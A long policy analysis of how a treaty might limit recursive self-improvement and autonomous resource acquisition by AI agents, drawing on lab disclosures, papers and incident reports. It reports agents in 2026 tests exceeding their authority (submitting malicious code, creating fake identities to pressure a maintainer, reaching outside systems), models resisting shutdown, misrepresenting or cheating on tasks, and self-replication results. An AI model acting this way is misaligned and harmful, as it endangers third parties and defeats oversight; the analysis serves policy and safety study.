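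Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, set its lower threshold at automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its higher threshold was accelerating progress enough to achieve in one year what would take two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

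These thresholds combine a comparison with human staff, which evaluators can test, and a measure of speed, which they can only observe. Using a fixed past period for comparison is sensible, because otherwise each year's faster pace would become the new baseline. The hardest part is determining what caused the faster progress, since a company may have better AI or may have bought more chips and hired more people. If crediting the AI would trigger the company's own safeguards, it has a strong incentive to credit the chips and staff instead.

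Anthropic may soon have to make that judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its 2026 stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The institute also accuses Anthropic of removing key tripwires for recursive self-improvement from the policy earlier in the year. A company can revise its own thresholds as it approaches them, which is one argument for putting them in a treaty.

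### From assistant to autonomous developer

RSI is easier to define as a scale than as a single event. The steps below describe a developer's practice, and the cycle times are approximate.

| Step | Who chooses the goal | Who approves | One cycle | Does the product do the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: AI suggests code | A person | A person, line by line | Minutes for a snippet, months for a new model | Only as a better assistant |
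| Coding agent: AI completes whole programming tasks | A person | A person reviews finished changes | Hours | It writes much of the code for the next model |
| Directed experimenter: AI runs experiments toward a set target | A person sets the target and the measure | A person judges the results | Hours to days | It runs many of the next model's experiments |
| Research lead: AI proposes and runs the experiments | A person picks the problem, AI the approach | A person supervises | Days to weeks | It leads parts of the next model's development |
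| Autonomous developer: AI designs, trains and deploys its successor | AI | AI, or nobody | As fast as computing power allows | Yes, all of it |

In both harmless and dangerous work, a better model helps to make the next one. The two differ in how many human decisions each round of improvement requires.

A test that Anthropic runs on each new model illustrates the directed experimenter. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic notes that the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would not speed up nearly as much. OpenAI also appears to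 be at this step. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described a largely automated process for training experimental models, in which AI systems run experiments under human direction.

In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents came close to filling the role of research lead. The company gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and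 wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A blanket ban on AI-led research would also have stopped this safety project.

People's clearest remaining advantage is in choosing goals. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other cases where the researcher's choice was good, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

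Human approval can remain a formal requirement even when it provides little oversight. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. After agents have acted, another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and around 50 of these reach a person, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosures. This may catch misbehaviour efficiently, but a rule that depends on explicit human approval, such as the IDAIS red line, would need to specify what the person must examine.

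Banning only the autonomous developer would allow nearly all current work, but the ban could come too late. Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which humans still set research directions, AI does most of the rest, and efficiency gains compound. Banning directed experiments too would prohibit routine engineering at every AI company. The most defensible line is probably between directed experiments and AI-led research, though inspectors would have to establish whether humans or the AI really chose the experiments.

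### When progress feeds on itself

Whether automated research accelerates depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Economists summarise this balance in one number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Let *E* be the total research effort so far and *S* the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. Each doubling of *E* yields *r* doublings of *S*, so *S* is proportional to *E* raised to the power *r*.

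If AI supplies all the effort, the AI workforce is 2*ʳ* times as productive after *E* has doubled once. The next doubling needs twice as much effort as the last, because the total to be doubled is twice as large, so it takes 2/2*ʳ* times as long. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

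Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and the company upgrades its AI researchers only at the end of each doubling.

| Doubling of research effort | Months if *r* = 1.5 | Months if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 18.2 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Total time | 34 | 95 |
| Total gain in efficiency | 181-fold | 11-fold |

With *r* at 1.5, the intervals between doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is physically impossible, and *r* would drop as the software approached its limits, but several years of progress could happen in a few months before then. With *r* at 0.7, AI still improves, and an 11-fold gain is significant, but progress slows down unless someone adds chips or people.

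### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated efficiency growth at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold, based mainly on the decline in the computing models need to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. For effort, he used the growth in staff at leading AI companies, which was 0.86 a year on the same scale, or about 2.4-fold. This gives *r* = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He also lists earlier estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

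An *r* of 1.07 would be an explosion only in the mathematical sense. In the worked example, the eleventh doubling would come about eight years after the start and still take more than seven months. Progress would speed up much more at higher values. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider values from 1.2 to 1.9, the range of central estimates for three subfields of AI. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months if AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way. A year's worth of today's progress would then take five weeks. The paper's many contributors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

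Using a single *r* assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the research tasks AI can already handle, from capability, which expands the share of tasks it can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of AI workers over more and more tasks. Both must grow fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself, which happened in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. Better data on efficiency alone would remove nearly half of the uncertainty about whether self-sustaining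 acceleration happens.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious result for the present, when AI does only part of the work. They measure capability on an index that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on how much faster engineers report working, they roughly estimate that the productivity gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and say this figure has been rising. They warn that acceleration may be brief, if the parts of the process that AI improves stop being the ones that matter, or narrow, with AI quickly getting better at optimising algorithms but not at most other useful work.

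None of these numbers would work as a treaty threshold, because *r* describes a whole research programme after the fact and the same data can support values on either side of 1. The estimates are more useful as a reason to demand the data, or to act before anyone knows whether *r* is above 1.

### The computing bottleneck

The main objection to these forecasts is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments, and a useful test of a new training method occupies 1,000 of them for ten days. The company can run about 3,650 such tests a year, whether a thousand AI researchers propose them or a million, though more researchers could choose the tests more carefully.

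*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) showed that the answer depends on how easily thinking can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next ones so much easier that human researchers alone would set it off, which has not happened. If σ is above 1, thinking can make up for missing chips, and an explosion looks at least possible. The paper's attempt to measure σ was inconclusive, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

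According to Chan and colleagues, whether software improvements alone could cause an explosion depends heavily on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause one. If small experiments can predict what works at large scale, as they sometimes do already, experiments would limit progress less. Final training runs, which can take three months or more, would also slow the cycle, although developers can keep improving an existing model through post-training.

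A computing bottleneck would help a treaty, since chips are much easier to limit than ideas. But a cap on the size of each training run would miss most of the relevant computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. The true share was probably higher, because Anthropic counted only the lines it could attribute to Claude and treated the rest as not Claude's, including code that other programs generated automatically. By the time of its stock-market filing, the company put the figure above 90 percent.

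The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress toward RSI. Much code is routine, and an engineer who types nothing may still make every important choice. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and concluded that a similar staff survey offered little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration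 before full automation.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides a more useful figure. IT之家 reports that the company gathered about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where humans are not involved. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

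By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and it led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the work with full autonomy. On the scale above, Anthropic therefore mostly uses coding agents and directed experimenters, and about a quarter of its work has reached AI leadership.

The measurement has weaknesses that a treaty body would have to fix. Claude rates its own contribution, and outsiders cannot check the ratings because Anthropic has published neither the task list nor the individual scores. Tadepalli notes that the company weights each category by the staff time spent on it. That could understate automation, because a task that AI takes over entirely no longer uses staff time and so loses its weight.

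AI systems are still worse than good researchers in some ways. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and systems with high benchmark scores do not always speed up real work. But an early automated pipeline completed a whole project, from the initial idea through the experiments to a finished paper, which reviewers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

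People still choose which problems to work on, and that choice may matter more than everything Claude does afterwards. Anthropic replies that breakthrough ideas are rare, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this work well. The best evidence for that reply is a November 2026 METR assessment, commissioned by Anthropic and described by Salvaggio. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8 times, just under the doubling in Anthropic's 2025 threshold. But Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors.

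### Whether to limit it now

Three civil-society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, published the *Statement on RSI 2026* on September 24, 2026, during the UN General Assembly. It calls on governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely". The signatories argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. They object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. They also want an authority that can require developers to demonstrate safety before using their most capable systems internally, where automated research takes place.

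Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) spoke for the Future of Life Institute and called on countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately until research has made it safe. He was repeating a demand by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Brakel also wanted more spending on hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States. In November Aguirre, the institute's president, said that Anthropic should stop pursuing RSI and push for laws that would bind its competitors too. He had already urged every country to halt RSI.

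The technical case for a limit rests on both oversight and speed. Chan and colleagues argue that people who take less part in AI research lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A model with harmful aims could "poison" its successors by passing on those aims undetected. A sudden lead could also let one company or state escape the checks that others place on it. If progress speeds up sharply, there would be no time to negotiate, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare limits in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", as the Future of Life Institute points out.

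Opponents can reply that RSI has no clear boundary. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors in an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange requests. The errors fell a thousandfold, and the engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. In another case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to one obscure setting in about two hours. The API work is ordinary software maintenance of the kind a bank might order. Fixing the crashes is also ordinary maintenance, but it directly speeds up the training of new models. Claude used the same skills for both tasks, and a rule that banned one would be hard to write without also banning the other.

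This argument is strong against a ban on AI writing AI code, but weaker against a limit higher up the scale. Inspectors would not need to classify every repair if the rule covered only AI-led research programmes at companies near the frontier. They would still have to judge borderline cases, such as an engineer who approves a research plan that Claude wrote. Existing treaties handle similar cases with declarations and size limits, and tolerate some error.

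Another group of critics thinks a limit would be premature. Models still fail some research tasks that people can complete, the 9 percent estimate is below the 15 percent threshold, and nobody has settled whether limited computing power will stop the loop. A limit would also delay medical and scientific benefits. Chan and colleagues, who favour preparing limits, acknowledge that a badly designed one could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. Waiting would be the better policy if acceleration came slowly and visibly, but the share of AI-led work at Anthropic rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, and outsiders learned of it only when the company chose to publish.

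The law professor Peter Salib doubts that AI systems would try to improve themselves. A capable system would face the same problem as its makers, since a smarter successor might not share its goals and could threaten it. Salib told a Lawfare podcast that the danger is lower than usually assumed if AI systems recognize this risk before they can improve themselves. His argument applies mainly to systems that have escaped human direction. At present, companies decide to automate AI research, and their models do the work when asked.

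Anthropic's position falls between the two camps. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but argues that a pause by one company would only change who is in front. It adds that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that an agreement would have to settle what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides. The AI Safety Connect signatories propose starting with the companies' own thresholds. Governments could not verify those thresholds without the kind of evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report.

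## What counts as autonomous resource acquisition

A treaty would need to distinguish between an AI obtaining resources, replicating itself, and seeking power as a means to other goals. Proposals for limits on AI often conflate the three.

Autonomous resource acquisition includes gaining even a single account, or a tiny amount of money or computing power, without authorisation from a responsible person. An agent that opens a second email account to get around a sending limit has acquired a resource, even if it never uses the account again.

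In autonomous replication, a system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) splits this into exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and adaptation, in which it copes with its new surroundings.

Power seeking is broader than autonomous resource acquisition. A power-seeking system gathers resources, keeps itself running and resists interference because all of these help with almost any objective. An agent can gain power without acquiring money, computers or other assets, for example by persuading its operator to drop a nightly review.

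An AI agent's unauthorized acquisition of resources and its self-copying can occur separately. An agent that guesses a colleague's password to finish a report has acquired access but has not copied itself. An agent that starts twenty copies of itself on its owner's servers, on the owner's instructions, has acquired nothing without permission. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) set separate red lines for copying and power seeking, and neither mentions money or computing power.

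Evaluators often combine resource acquisition with other abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early METR report, defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as four abilities. A system must be able to make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. Anthropic's variant, quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), adds exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people. These combined definitions make sense for forecasting danger, but they would make poor scope clauses in a treaty, because a system that could steal large sums of money but could not install itself on new machines would fall outside METR's definition.

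### Why almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources whatever their designers built them for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Money, for example, would help a system trying to cure malaria as much as one trying to corner the market in tin. Critics dispute each of the argument's four premises.

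Concern about autonomous resource acquisition assumes that advanced AI systems pursue goals, choosing actions for their expected results across many situations. The main objection is that language models may have no stable goals, only habits that vary with the prompt. The evidence does not settle this. In one study that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, 16 models faced the threat of shutdown, and some acted to prevent it. But the scenario made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal, and role-playing could also explain the result. The assumption is more plausible for agents than for chatbots, because developers train agents to keep working toward a result over many steps.

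The argument also depends on resources being useful for nearly every goal. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021 for idealised agents trained by reward, as Uuk and colleagues note. For example, suppose a system can go left, which leads to one outcome, or right, where it can later choose among three. If the values of the four outcomes are random, the best one is on the right three times in four. With 99 outcomes on the right, the best one is there 99 times in 100. Money and computing power are like the right-hand path because they keep more outcomes within reach.

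However, developers do not pick goals at random, and an agent whose goal is to book a table for four has no use for a data centre. Defenders reply that even an agent with a modest goal could seek more certainty, for example by checking the booking repeatedly. That holds only if the agent gives no weight to the resources that checking uses.

A further premise is that the system can work out that resources would help and is competent enough to get them. Critics' long-standing objection that real systems fail at this outside the laboratory has become much weaker since 2023, as the replication tests below suggest.

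Finally, the argument assumes that nothing outweighs the incentive. Omohundro himself wrote that these tendencies would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Developers do train models to respect limits, and an agent that depends on paying customers may gain more by following the rules than by stealing. The 2026 incidents are mostly evidence about this premise, and they suggest that current training counteracts the incentive only some of the time.

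Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not help an inspector recognise a breach. It implies that harmless agents will also seek resources, because resources help with harmless goals.

### Why the bare phrase fails as a ban

AI agents already buy goods, rent servers and open accounts for their users. In METR's 2023 tests, the evaluators supplied a cloud-computing account for some tasks, and an email account and a debit card for another. Cloud companies have long offered autoscaling, in which a program rents more servers when a website gets busy, without anyone approving each one, and releases them when traffic drops. A treaty that banned "AI systems that autonomously acquire computing power" could, on a plain reading, prohibit an online shop from letting an AI model manage its autoscaling.

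"Autonomously" can mean that no person approved a particular purchase or that no person gave the system authority to make purchases at all. Agents are useful because they can act without step-by-step approval, so a ban should apply only when the system lacks authority. A treaty therefore has to define authority.

### A test with five elements

A workable test would combine five elements:

- **Authority.** An identifiable person has allowed the agent to obtain this kind of resource, and had the right to do so. A criminal can tell an agent to take over strangers' computers but cannot authorise it.
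- **A ceiling.** That person set a limit in money or computing time beforehand, and the agent cannot raise it.
- **Traceability.** Records connect every account, payment and rented machine to that person.
- **Revocation.** The person can withdraw the resources at once, without the agent's cooperation.
- **Duration.** The resources end with the task unless the person renews them.

Acquiring resources without authority, or above the ceiling, would breach the ban. Whoever runs the agent would have to provide for traceability, revocation and an end date, because a breach is much harder to find or undo without them.

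An agent's ceiling should also cover its copies. If an agent with a $500 limit starts ten copies of itself, the copies should share the $500 rather than get $500 each. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) addresses the wider problem of conserving authority when agents are replaced, split into copies or rolled back to earlier versions.

Suppose a chemist at a drug company gives an agent $20,000 to screen molecules against a bacterial protein. The agent rents 200 cloud machines at $2 an hour each for 40 hours, spends $16,000, reports its best candidates and shuts the machines down. In a second case, the results are ambiguous, so the agent runs the machines for another 20 hours and spends $24,000 in total. In a third case, a different agent sells translations online and uses the income to pay for the server it runs on.

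| Element | Drug screen within budget | Drug screen over budget | Agent that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, from the chemist | Only for the first $20,000 | At the start, but it can lapse unnoticed |
| Ceiling | Kept | Exceeded by $4,000 | None, if spending can grow with income |
| Traceability | Yes | Yes on the company's account, perhaps not on another | Only if the owner's name is on the accounts |
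| Revocation | Yes | Yes on the company's account, perhaps not on another | Only if the owner controls the accounts |
| Do resources outlast the task? | No | Not if the machines shut down | Yes, because the task has no end |

The screen within budget passes easily, although no person approved any of the 200 rentals. A treaty that caught it would be badly drafted.

How the agent went over budget matters more than the $4,000. If the company's cloud account had no hard limit and the agent kept going, the company made a bookkeeping mistake that national rules could deal with. If the account did have a limit and the agent got around it by opening a new account or using a colleague's card, the agent obtained resources that nobody had authorised. A treaty should cover only the second case, and even then a small overrun should probably lead to a report and a correction before any penalty.

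An agent that pays for itself is the hardest case, because it can begin lawfully and drift out of anyone's control. An ordinary agent stops when someone stops paying the bill. An agent that costs $300 a month to run and earns $290 will also stop unless its owner adds money, but one that earns $360 has a surplus of 20 percent. If 100 such agents spent their surplus each month on more copies that earned equally well, there would be about 890 after one year and 7,950 after two. By then the owner might have lost interest, gone bankrupt or died. A treaty need not forbid agents to earn money, but it could require an owner to hold the accounts, set a spending limit that does not rise with income, and renew the agent's authority at set intervals.

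The test measures authorisation but not scale, so a company that gave an agent ten billion dollars to spend would pass if it kept full records and an off switch. The treaty would need a separate limit on the concentration of resources in authorised systems. A government could also claim to have authorised its agents to seize computers abroad, so authorisation to use a resource has to come from its owner.

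### What replication tests have found

METR's early work is now mainly of historical interest. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each one 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning a small language model on a rented server. The tasks were meant to be easier than surviving unaided on the internet, but the agents completed only the easiest ones. On a simulated fraud task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as its target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication, but warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation.

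The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) followed with RepliBench, which tests the separate skills that replication requires, such as obtaining computing power independently. AISI found that several of these skills were improving by the third quarter of 2025, though only in controlled, simplified environments. Success rates in AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

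Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. RepliBench, which tested many separate skills, suggested that models could not yet replicate themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested fewer but more complete scenarios, suggested that models were approaching this ability, but did not demonstrate the entire process under realistic obstacles. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk, and covers only systems released up to mid-2025.

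Newer results are stronger. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic of whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would be able to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

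Such a replicator would spread slowly, taking days to double, but it would have no central point to shut off. If it doubled every three days and did not run out of vulnerable devices, one copy would become about a thousand in a month.

The researchers simplified the experiments by removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Critics also objected that the model controlling the experiments ran elsewhere and did not itself spread, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). This is partly an argument about definitions, which a treaty would have to settle. If a large model in a data centre installs small models on thousands of devices, it has not copied itself, but it has acquired computing power without authorisation. A ban on unauthorised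 acquisition would cover this case whether or not it counts as replication.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The July 2026 test by the UK's AISI provides the clearest evidence so far of AI agents obtaining resources that nobody meant them to have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The evaluators had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Two of the seven models were responsible for all ten.

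| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security team's alert and found no resulting harm, though it said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

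The accounts behind those identities fail nearly every element of the five-element test. No person had authorised them, and false names and hidden network traffic obscured who was responsible. AISI needed the hosting platform's help to remove what the agents had left behind. The resources also outlasted the task, as one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had set no limit on the number of accounts, and a spending limit would not have caught any of this because the accounts cost little or nothing.

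The setup explains some of the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents not to approach real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It described three on July 30 and identified the fourth in August. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The models never departed from their exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic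 considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases, some of them on government websites. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a browsing tool. All but submitting a form involve access, so they fall within the definition of resource acquisition. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports a form case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model exceeded its authority but acquired nothing, so a treaty would need a different clause to cover such acts.

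These incidents offer limited support for the argument from instrumental goals. Agents obtained accounts and access because these were useful for something else, and their training did not reliably prevent it. But they were trying to finish an assigned exercise, and there is no sign that they were gathering resources for general use. A ban on acquiring resources without authority would therefore cover these incidents, but a ban on "seeking power" might not.

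### Being able and being disposed

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a disposition is how likely it is to do it in given circumstances. METR's 2023 tests deliberately measured only capability. When an agent refused a step, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue. In the fraud task, this happened ten times, or for about 6 percent of the agent's actions. Transformer reported that AISI, at the time of its replication results, had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

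An agent that scores high on the ability to copy itself is not necessarily inclined to do so. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) placed more than 20 agents in realistic working conditions and measured how often and how far they copied themselves beyond what the work allowed. An agent's success rate at replicating was a poor guide to its risk of doing this.

A model's own statements are not a reliable guide either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the July scenario. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced behaviour. The paper recommends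 treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

Rare behavior is also easy to miss in testing. If a model oversteps in one run out of a thousand, a test of 122 runs has about an 89 percent chance of missing it. If the same model ran a million tasks a day for customers, it would overstep about a thousand times a day.

### Banning the capability or the conduct

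A ban on the capability to acquire resources or replicate would cover far more models than a ban on doing so without authority. Customers pay for most of the abilities on METR's list, such as doing freelance-style work, renting servers, installing software and trying another approach when one fails. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, cites earlier findings that more capable models get further in replication tests, which suggests that general ability carries over to replication. A capability ban would already cover GLM-5.2 and every stronger model, going by Zhou and Freeman's results, at least if simplified tests counted.

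The definition may soon cover small models too. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion text fragments takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about one thirty-seventh of California's threshold for a frontier model. Inspectors who watched only the largest training runs would miss it. If its developer had already published the weights, no government could recall every copy.

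Supporters of a capability ban can answer that rules on conduct take effect too late. Once a replicator has spread across millions of household devices, punishing its owner, if it still has one, cannot undo the breach. METR left escape from a developer's control out of its definition for a similar reason. It wanted to bound the risk even if someone had leaked or stolen the weights, since a thief could train away a model's good behaviour. This is a serious argument for people who would accept a halt to most frontier AI, but it is much less useful for a treaty that aims to leave medicine and science unrestricted.

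A more practical treaty would ban the conduct and use the capability to decide who has extra duties. Governments would have to make unauthorised acquisition and replication illegal, whether a person ordered it or failed to prevent it. Anyone running a model above an agreed capability threshold would have to meet all five elements of the test before giving it money, accounts or open internet access, and report any breach. Developers would need to secure the weights of such models, since a thief would ignore those duties. These rules would have applied to the July test before any agent acted, and AISI would have had to restrict the internet access or justify it. The chemist could keep the drug-screening agent, even though an agent that can rent 200 machines to screen molecules can probably rent one to run itself.

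## Medicine and science as a permitted category

Most people who want to limit advanced AI also want to protect medicine and science, but both terms are broad. Medicine could mean reading scans, designing drugs, running clinical trials or scheduling hospital staff. Science includes cryptography, nuclear physics and machine learning. A treaty that exempted all of science would exempt recursive self-improvement (RSI), because AI research is a science. Drafters would have to exclude AI research from the exemption or write separate rules for it.

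The rest of scientific AI can be divided into four kinds: application-specific models, biological design tools, general-purpose models that scientists use, and agents that plan and run research.

### What each kind has achieved

The best-known application-specific model is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Transformer, DeepMind released predictions for every protein in the human body in July 2021, when 50 years of laboratory work had covered about half of them. AlphaFold's developers had unusually good conditions because they could train it on a large, standardised database of known structures, they knew exactly what a correct answer looked like, and biologists already had ways to check its predictions.

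In a Swedish trial called MASAI, more than 105,000 women had mammograms. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan as usual. For the other half, software first scored each scan for risk, and a single radiologist read most of the low-risk ones. In results published in 2025, using the software reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Finding more cancers does not prove that fewer women will die, since some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The software only reads mammograms, so the result did not require a general-purpose model.

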